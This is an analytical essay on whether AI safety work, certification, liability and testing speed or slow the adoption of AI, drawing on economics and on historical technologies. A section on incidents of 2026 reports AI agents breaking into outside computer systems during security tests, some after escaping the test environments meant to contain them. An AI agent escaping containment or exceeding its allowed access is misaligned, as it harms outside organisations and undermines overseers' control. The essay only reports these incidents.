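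Testing also costs money. In the second case, testing adds only 1.3 per tool offered, so a test that cost more than that would do more harm than good. Metzger concluded in *Theory of Minimum Quality Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, that a minimum standard in a lemons market may or may not benefit society. A compulsory standard is riskier than a voluntary certificate because buyers have different needs. A tool that is too unreliable for a clinic may suit a hobbyist, who can ignore a missing certificate but can't buy a banned product.

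It may be harder to design safety tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones than to pay for them. Wilson estimated in 2024 that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of what Google spent on training its Gemini model. But Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. Krueger's objection that tests of the most advanced systems can reveal danger but not prove safety also applies.

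People don't always behave like the buyers in the example. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems. When people could see each system's accuracy, they used AI no more often but chose fewer bad systems. A small group saw everything they needed to pick a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, but delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions. The study was a game played for small sums, but it suggests that better information can improve people's choices without increasing adoption, and that people remain somewhat reluctant to use AI even when they can be certain of its quality.

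### One company's accident, everyone's reputation

Safety work may also speed up adoption by preventing a disaster that would turn people against a whole technology. GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* warned that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust that the European AI industry needs. Tegmark made the same point by citing thalidomide.

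Preventing an accident helps adoption of AI in general only if people would have blamed the technology rather than the company. They are more likely to do so when they can't tell one company's product from another's, just as buyers in Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Even then, an accident might damage AI's reputation without reducing its use much, because many people already use AI without trusting it. The effect is probably larger in institutions such as hospitals, where a manager may have to explain why the hospital kept using a kind of software that had just killed someone elsewhere.

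Even if accidents set back a whole field, each company has too little reason to prevent them. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge sellers as a group, the rewards for good quality go mainly to the group. Suppose ten companies would each lose $1 billion if any of them caused a disaster. One of them could spend $200 million to make a disaster 10 percentage points less likely. This would save the industry an expected $1 billion but save the company itself only $100 million, so the company would lose money by doing it. Economists call this free riding, because each company hopes to benefit from care that the others pay for.

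Companies sometimes find a way round this. Arbel describes how, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a body to spread safety standards that regulators had not yet written into their rules. Akerlof was wary of such bodies, because an institution large enough to protect a whole market's reputation can also gain unhealthy power over that market.

Free riding is harder to overcome if safety is also a selling point, because a company that sells itself as the safe choice wants to keep its safety methods secret. A company that fears an accident anywhere in its industry wants rivals to copy them. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes tax credits for safety research, and patents that would let rivals use a safety method for a modest fee. He cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured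 and, by his account, gave it 1 to 2 per cent. If buyers rewarded all useful safety work, companies wouldn't need subsidies to do it, so the case for public money is strongest for the safety work that does least to help sell the product.

### Who pays for the harm?

Companies that buy AI worry that they will be the ones sued if it goes wrong, according to Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group. She was speaking on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026). *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found that users of healthcare AI also worry about who is accountable when it contributes to a patient's injury.

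Aguirre told the Canadian committee that users should be liable for systems they meaningfully control, and that developers and the organisations that deploy a system should share liability where control is inadequate. Safety work would help courts apply such a rule. In negligence law, a company can usually defend itself by showing it took reasonable care, and Arbel argues that established safety practices would give judges a standard for reasonable care.

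Clear liability also makes it easier to insure against mistakes. If a tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, the average cost is $5,000 a year. A small clinic that could not survive the claim might pay an insurer $6,000 a year to cover it. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* describes how the AI Underwriting Company is writing insurance standards for AI agents so that businesses feel more confident about using them. The piece presents the case from the point of view of investors in safety companies.

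This only helps if uncertainty is what deters the clinic. A clear law that makes the clinic pay for every error could deter it even more. The maker of IDx-DR avoided this problem by accepting liability itself, but a company is unlikely to do that for a general chatbot, which people can use in ways the company never tested.

Insurers can also face the lemons problem. Suppose half of all clinics have well-tested tools that lead to claims of $2,000 a year on average, and the other half have poor tools that lead to claims of $10,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $6,000. Many clinics with good tools will go without insurance at that price, which leaves the insurer with mostly the clinics with poor tools and pushes the premium towards $10,000. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why older Americans struggled to buy health insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 per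 cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. A good safety test would let the insurer charge each clinic a price that reflects its risk, so insurance for AI depends on the same tests that buyers need.

Liability can reduce free riding too. If the law made the company that caused the disaster pay the industry's whole $10 billion loss, the company would gain by spending $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. But companies can go bankrupt before they pay that much, which weakens their incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

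### Why start early?

Some choices are much easier to change during planning than afterwards. Wiaterek and colleagues give the example of the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. They blame a failure to consider local risks. A hospital could face a similar problem if it builds its records and training around an AI tool and then discovers that the tool can't show how it reached a decision. A company that releases a model for anyone to download can't recall it, and users can remove most of its safeguards.

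Rules and standards also take years to agree on. The European Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018, ethical guidelines a year later and its plan for legislation in 2020. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but it was still not fully in effect in February 2026. If work on standards doesn't start until buyers ask for certificates, the buyers may have to wait a long time. RLHF shows the advantage of starting early, as researchers had worked on it for about five years before OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

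But people who start early have to guess which dangers will matter. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, counts safety work done before a technology is introduced as part of progress. It also describes a critic in 1820s Britain who, before any passenger locomotive service existed, wanted parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) argues that ordinary use can reveal problems nobody predicted. At Penda Health, for example, managers learned only after the launch that clinicians were ignoring serious warnings.

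Regulators can require the protections users most need from the start and add detailed rules after seeing how people use a service. Kenya's central bank did this with M-PESA, a mobile money service. It let M-PESA start in 2007 on certain conditions, including that customers' money stayed in a trust at a bank, and brought in detailed regulations only in 2014. The same approach would suit AI tools whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, but not a model that nobody can withdraw after its release.

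### Trust that a system hasn't earned

Visible safety work can also persuade people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In the example with 100 tools, suppose the laboratory passes every tool but buyers still believe it uses its strict test. They expect an average value of 7.6 and buy all 100, but the real average is −2. Adoption is twice as high as with the honest test, so the certificate looks successful by that measure, but the buyers lose 200 in total instead of gaining 380.

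This mistake is easier to make with AI, which can seem trustworthy when it isn't. *Reasons not to trust AI* argues that people judge one another partly by small signs, such as nervousness when someone lies. AI systems may not show those signs, and developers train them to appear trustworthy. RLHF adds to the problem because it rewards answers that raters like, including wrong answers they fail to spot. Christiano himself warned against equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment.

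Too much trust can also cause the accidents that safety work is meant to prevent. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although a person was sitting behind the wheel to take over. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that American investigators named "automation complacency" as a major factor, meaning that people stop watching a machine closely once they rely on it. Erlei and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiment, where people still handed over too many decisions when most of the available systems were bad and they had no information about quality.

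A certificate that states how often a tool fails, and on which tasks, would help more than a general seal of approval. In a 2025 essay, Aguirre asks for something similar for systems that act on their own, a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Such a number might put off some buyers whom a seal would have reassured, but others could use it to decide when to check the tool's work.

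## Did safer technologies spread faster?

If safety work speeds up adoption, technologies should spread faster once they become safer and stall after public failures. Some have, but others spread while they were dangerous or stalled despite a good safety record. We can't observe how the same technology would have spread if it had been safer or more dangerous, so every case leaves room for other explanations. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people remember disasters better than technologies that worked without incident.

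### Cars and aeroplanes

Cars spread while they were very dangerous. In 1921, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, roughly twenty times today's rate, yet Americans drove thirteen times as many miles in 1960 as in 1921. Cars and roads became safer over those decades, but carmakers came to believe that buyers didn't care about safety.

Their main evidence was Ford's 1956 campaign, which advertised a set of safety features called Lifeguard and offered seat belts for an extra $9. Arbel recounts that the campaign gave Ford no advantage over its competitors, and that Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his manager was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Chevrolet had already outsold Ford in 1955.

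Arbel's counterexample is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, let its rivals copy the design and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. But a strong brand doesn't show that the belt made people buy cars sooner, and only about 14 per cent of Americans wore seat belts in 1983, fifteen years after US law first required them in new cars. The figure is now above 90 per cent, mainly because states began to fine people for not wearing them.

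Aviation fits the claim much better. In 1926, the US government began to license pilots and inspect aircraft, under a law that the industry had asked for because it thought flying would never become a large business without federal safety standards. Investigators have since studied crashes and published the causes so that every airline can learn from them. Between 1968 and 1977, passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a commercial flight. Between 2018 and 2022, the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million. The number of passengers per year rose from about 310 million in 1970 to 4.5 billion in 2019. At the old death rate, 4.5 billion trips would kill nearly 13,000 people a year, or 35 a day, and it is hard to believe that so many people would fly at that risk. But fares also fell and incomes rose, so safety may have allowed the growth without causing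 it.

Individual accidents have hurt manufacturers more than they have hurt air travel. The British company de Havilland introduced the first jet airliner, the Comet, in 1952. Three broke up in the air within two years, and the authorities grounded the rest. A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, but Boeing's larger 707 followed within weeks and won most of the market. The accidents ended de Havilland's lead and may have delayed jet travel by a few years, but airlines and passengers still adopted jets quickly. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing had more cancellations than new orders in 2019, yet more people flew that year than in any previous year.

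### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for ending the growth of nuclear power in the country. The Pennsylvania reactor partly melted down in March 1979 but released little radiation. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. By September 1974, they had already postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey notes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

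Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and the cost of a reactor had more than doubled. Time attributes part of that cost to tighter regulation, and says safety and environmental concerns helped stretch construction from about seven years to twelve. Work meant to make reactors safer probably slowed their adoption, at least in the short run.

The Three Mile Island accident still slowed nuclear power somewhat. In January 1980, a group of utilities dropped plans for four plants, blaming both weak demand and the political and regulatory uncertainty that followed the accident (The Christian Science Monitor, *The day four nuclear plants weren't built*). Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the accident halted the growth of nuclear power, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear could have avoided 2.3 million premature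 deaths. But they start from a goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

France is further evidence against blaming the accident alone. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about a quarter in 1980 to three quarters in 1990, even though the French had heard the same news. France had little oil or gas of its own and a state-owned utility that could carry out a national plan.

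American utilities responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Arbel praises for spreading safety standards. The institute didn't bring back orders for new reactors. Five years after the accident, OTA, the office that advised the US Congress on technology, called nuclear power an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". But existing reactors became more productive, generating about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. Better safety practice may have helped, since a well-run reactor breaks down less often. Utilities also faced more competition in the 1990s and sold many plants to specialist operators, which may explain some of the gain. If safety practice did contribute, its benefit was more electricity from each reactor, so counting new orders wouldn't capture it.

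### Gene therapy and genetically modified crops

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or changing genes, often with a modified virus that carries the new gene into the patient's cells. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disease, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with such a virus. The FDA found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules and failed to report serious side effects promptly, and it halted the university's gene therapy trials. Three years later, French doctors reported that children they had treated with gene therapy for a severe immune disease were developing leukaemia.

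The number of new gene therapy trials dipped in the early 2000s but never collapsed. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. Fear and stricter oversight probably explain some of the wait, but gene therapy also didn't work very well yet. In 1995, a panel for the US National Institutes of Health had concluded that no trial had clearly helped patients and that researchers were overselling their results.

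Safer viruses helped solve both problems. James Wilson, who had directed the institute behind the Gelsinger trial, turned to a family of viruses that provokes a weaker immune reaction. His laboratory discovered the one that now carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants that the FDA approved in 2019. This is good evidence that safety work can speed up adoption by making a product better. It is weaker evidence that safety work does so by reassuring people, since parents of a dying child will accept large risks for a treatment that works.

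Genetically modified (GM) crops are a clear example of a technology that many people rejected despite its good safety record. Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of them in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, mostly in North and South America. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no sound evidence that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Yet European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

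European shoppers didn't object to genetically modified (GM) food at first. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began to sell tomato paste that was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper than ordinary paste, and it sold well. In 1998, a scientist announced on television that GM potatoes had harmed his rats. Other scientists found serious flaws in his experiment, and nobody had shown that the tomato paste harmed anyone, but its sales fell and the supermarkets withdrew it.

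Europe's approval process for GM food is among the strictest in the world, so strict approval evidently didn't reassure people enough. But distrust also helped to make the rules strict, so the rules can't fully explain low adoption. The cattle disease BSE had just destroyed much of the public's faith in food regulators, because British officials had wrongly said it posed no danger to people who ate beef. GM crops also mainly benefited farmers, so shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food. American shoppers mostly couldn't make that choice, because GM food wasn't labelled there.

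### Waymo and Cruise

The rivals Waymo and Cruise started from unusually similar positions in August 2023, when California allowed both to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise belonged mainly to General Motors.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

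Waymo kept growing, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000, and by the end of October it operated in 15 American cities, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). The fatal self-driving accident in Arizona in 2018 happened in the Phoenix area, where Waymo's cars have now driven more miles without a human driver than anywhere else.

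Waymo publishes an unusually detailed comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. Human drivers would have been in about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the result, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

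The figure of 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Quartz (2026) also points out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. And 271 million miles is too few for a good comparison of deaths. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, and at that rate Waymo could expect only three or four deaths.

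The contrast between the two companies is good evidence that a regulator's trust can decide whether a product survives. Waymo got permission to carry passengers in San Diego in mid-August 2026 (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026) and opened to the public there by 2 September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), so its cars were evidently ready before the permit. The contrast is also evidence that one company's accident doesn't have to ruin a whole industry, since passengers and officials could tell the two fleets apart.

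But the comparison can't show that Waymo grew because it was safer. Cruise had also published figures in which its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers, and the state accused it of hiding facts as well as running unsafe cars. Waymo had been working on the problem since 2009 and had a richer owner. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million, and few companies could keep expanding with losses that large. Waymo may also have grown because passengers like having a car to themselves.

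The best safety evidence also came after the launch. Human drivers in these cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a company's cars must drive about 14 million miles without one before it can be 95 per cent confident that their rate is lower. Waymo needed years of testing to get its permits, but only wide use could produce data this convincing.

### Do labels and approvals change people's choices?

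Experiments can isolate the effect of reassurance, because researchers can show different people the same AI system with or without a certificate. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment in medicine, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of clinic visits with randomly combined features and chose one visit from each pair.

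| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than a specialist | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI is as good as a general practitioner | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data that represent the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
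| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital | No certificate | 11.1 |
| Certificate from the local hospital | No certificate | 7.8 |

On average, people chose an approved system about 56 per cent of the time and an unapproved one about 44 per cent. Approval had an effect, but good performance mattered more. Every visit involved AI and people could not refuse it, so the experiment shows which AI system they would prefer but not whether approval would lead more of them to use AI.

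*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) came closer to measuring that. In one of its two experiments, 340 American patients each saw four labels, one at a time, for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. When the label mentioned a regulator's approval, the odds that people said they would use the app were 73 per cent higher. If half would have said yes without it, about 63 per cent would have said yes with it. Information about how the maker managed safety had less influence, which may mean that patients care more about a regulator's approval than about the safety work behind it. But the experiment compared two kinds of safety audit, so it couldn't show how people would react to a device with no audit.

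Certificates had a similar effect outside medicine. Scharowski (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* and found that a label made them more willing to use AI, especially for important decisions. Interviews suggested that labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about performance. In three experiments for *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that a label raised trust and the intention to use AI, but that people who had seen a labelled system were then less willing to use one without a label. Certificates can therefore move customers from one product to another without adding many new ones, and could even reduce total use if most products lack them.

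Other experiments found little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an AI adviser should invest. People whose adviser had no guarantee invested about €51,700 on average, compared with about €54,500 for those whose adviser had a certificate from a well-known German testing agency and about €56,000 for those whose adviser had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. These differences were small enough to be chance, and trust was no higher with a certificate or a proof. However, people who heard that their investment had made money trusted the adviser far more than those who heard that it had lost money, even though the researchers had told them that the market was partly responsible.

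Calling AI in cars "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't significantly change how people judged specific situations, though it made the technology seem easier to use. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested this in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* by giving 478 people guidelines that used one word or the other.

Warnings may also change opinions more than behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their stated wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they were no more willing to apologise or make amends than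 people who saw no warning.

None of these experiments recorded whether anybody later used or bought an AI product. People often say they would use something and then don't, and the participants who imagined themselves as patients or investors had nothing to lose. Patients also rarely choose a hospital's software. A better test would offer some hospital managers a tool with an independent certificate and others the same tool without one, then count how many bought it and how many of their clinicians still used it a year later.

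### AI use after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Some had escaped from test environments meant to contain them, while others had internet access by mistake. That autumn, several American states sued OpenAI over harm they said ChatGPT had done to its users, and California sued over one of the break-ins. If public failures of safety quickly drive people away from AI, use or sales should have fallen.

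Google's cloud business, which sells computing and AI services to companies, earned 103 per cent more revenue in July to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In October, Google announced that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Developers have tightened some of their own rules, for instance by cutting off internet access during tests, but lawsuits have not yet forced any of them to withdraw a major product.

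This counts against the simplest version of the adoption claim, but it doesn't fairly test every version. Use might have grown even faster without the incidents, and nobody can observe that. The break-ins harmed outside organisations rather than chatbot users, who had little reason to think their own work was in danger. Businesses also sign contracts for cloud services well in advance. A hospital that lost confidence in AI in August might keep paying for it until the contract ended, or drop a plan to buy more, and neither would show up in sales for that quarter.

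## When does safety work cost more than it saves?

A hospital that drops its plan to buy a useful AI tool may harm patients, but nobody will ever know which ones. Slow approval of medicines has the same effect. When someone dies while a working treatment awaits approval, the death certificate lists only the disease. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. They may have to explain to Congress why they approved a drug that killed people, but if they hold back a drug that would have saved more people, they seldom hear from those people's families.

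### What slow drug approval cost

In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached patients in the US years later than patients in Britain. He estimated that a heart drug such as the beta-blocker practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA didn't approve a beta-blocker for heart attack survivors until 1981. But practolol itself damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The delay to beta-blockers as a group probably led to many deaths, although caution about practolol prevented injuries.

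In 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that American delays in approving drugs caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while the extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. Totals like these depend heavily on guesses about which drugs doctors would have prescribed.

A change in the law provides better evidence. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines. The typical approval time for a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the earlier access. They also calculated, as an extreme upper limit, that patients lost 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Subtracting that loss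 from the lowest estimate of the gain still leaves 84,000 years.

Faster reviews may still have let through some unsafe drugs. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 per cent in the eight years after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed some of the data, but rushing to meet a deadline could plausibly cause mistakes.

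The extra reviewers mostly sped up the review of the same trial results. The reform is therefore a good argument for paying for faster safety checks, but not for skipping the trials, which most drug candidates fail.

Self-driving cars are an example of the same problem in AI. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2017 that allowing these cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades. The gain would shrink if early crashes turned the public against the cars.

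### A simple break-even

Suppose that testing delays a tool by D years and lowers by p the chance of an accident that would halt its use for T years. Testing then costs D years of use and saves p × T years on average. Counting only time in use, it pays when

$$p \times T > D$$

If testing delays adoption by one year and an accident would halt it for ten, testing must cut the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points, for example from 15 per cent to below 5 per cent.

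Many tools can't meet this condition. If the chance of the accident starts at 5 per cent, no test can lower it by 10 percentage points. A shorter halt makes the condition stricter. The Comet airliner returned to service after about four years, and with T = 4, a year of testing has to lower the risk by more than 25 points.

The accident also does harm of its own. If the tool saves b lives a year and the accident would kill K people, the accident wipes out another K/b years of benefit, and the condition becomes

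$$p\left(T + \frac{K}{b}\right) > D$$

For a tool that saves 1,000 lives a year, with a one-year delay and a ten-year halt, the results are:

| People killed by the accident | Equivalent years of benefit | Fall in risk needed to justify the delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

A flaw in software that reads scans might kill dozens of people before anyone noticed, but those deaths would hardly change how much safety work must reduce the risk to justify a delay. A system that could help someone start an epidemic belongs near the bottom of the table, where even a small reduction in risk justifies a long delay. The required reduction also depends on the tool's benefit. If a tool saves 100,000 lives a year, an accident that kills 10,000 people lowers the required reduction only from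 10 points to 9.9.

In practice p is usually a guess, but adopters have some control over D. If a hospital group uses a tool on a third of its patients during the year of testing, it loses two thirds of a year's benefit, so the required reduction in risk is 6.7 points instead of 10. Testing can also make up for some of the lost time if the results persuade more hospitals to buy the tool.

### Adopting slowly while learning

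The break-even treats delay as a single decision. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly a whole economy should take up a technology when people learn about its dangers over time. In their model, the new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may turn out to cause a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

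$$\text{extra output per year} \;\ge\; \mu\,\lambda\,\eta \times \text{loss if the sector is stuck}$$

Here μ (mu) is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ (lambda) is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is, and η (eta) is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the condition differently, as the largest potential damage at which a sector should adopt the technology.

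A hypothetical sector would gain $8 million a year from adopting a new technology, but would lose $1 billion if a disaster happened and it could not stop using the technology. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous (μ), a 10 per cent chance each year that a dangerous technology causes a disaster (λ), and a 50 per cent chance that the sector would then be stuck with it (η). The expected loss is 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8 per cent. The expected loss is then about $4 million a year, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt.

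The best path for adoption across the economy starts slowly and speeds up, with the sectors that could do the most damage adopting last. Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, because the damage will be greater in a sector that can't stop using it. Without regulation, companies adopt too early because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax helps but generally isn't enough, because some sectors are more dangerous than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the tentative recommendation as a tax combined with restrictions on particular uses.

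The case for waiting depends on η, which is higher when it is harder for sectors to switch back. If every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. It is close to zero for scan-reading software that a hospital can turn off, but much higher for a model released for download.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn about AI's dangers. In the basic model, they learn simply by waiting. Gans (2024) shows that early adoption can be better than waiting if people discover harms mainly by using AI, because slower adoption then slows learning. The argument for early use is strongest where users can undo the harm. Gans also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, citing Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

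### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster leaves the economy damaged but still running. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered one that kills everybody. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by g a year but carries a yearly risk δ (delta) of human extinction, and society chooses when to stop using it. It should stop when

$$\frac{g}{\delta} = v$$

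where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones starts v at 6 and assumes growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, so g/δ is 10 and AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, v rises, because they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose by dying.

How long society should keep using AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where doubling anyone's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, v reaches 10 only when people are about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and by then the total chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses value faster, at another rate economists often assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ would be 5, which is less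 than the starting value of v, so society should never use AI.

The model's answer jumps from 40 years to zero when one unknown number doubles, so a government can't rely on it to decide what to do, but it does show which facts matter. It also leaves out safety research, because it assumes the yearly risk never falls. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added safety progress to the model, and corrected results from August 2025 include cases where a pause is best. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points to another assumption, that society can make a collective decision about AI, and calls it "a big if".

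The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also helps people live longer. People would be accepting one risk of death to avoid another, and additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional consumption.

### Bostrom's argument from people alive today

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, has argued for both long and short delays. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people alive now and concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

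He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting isn't safe either. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

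$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. If safety work lowers the risk each year, it may be better to wait, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies launching as soon as the risk falls to

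$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None |
| 10% | 19% or less | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% or less | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% or less | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only if safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if it is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. The results also depend on assuming an enormous gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years, a risk that started at 50 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year would have to reach about 6 per cent before waiting stopped making sense, which would take nearly 20 years instead of 9.

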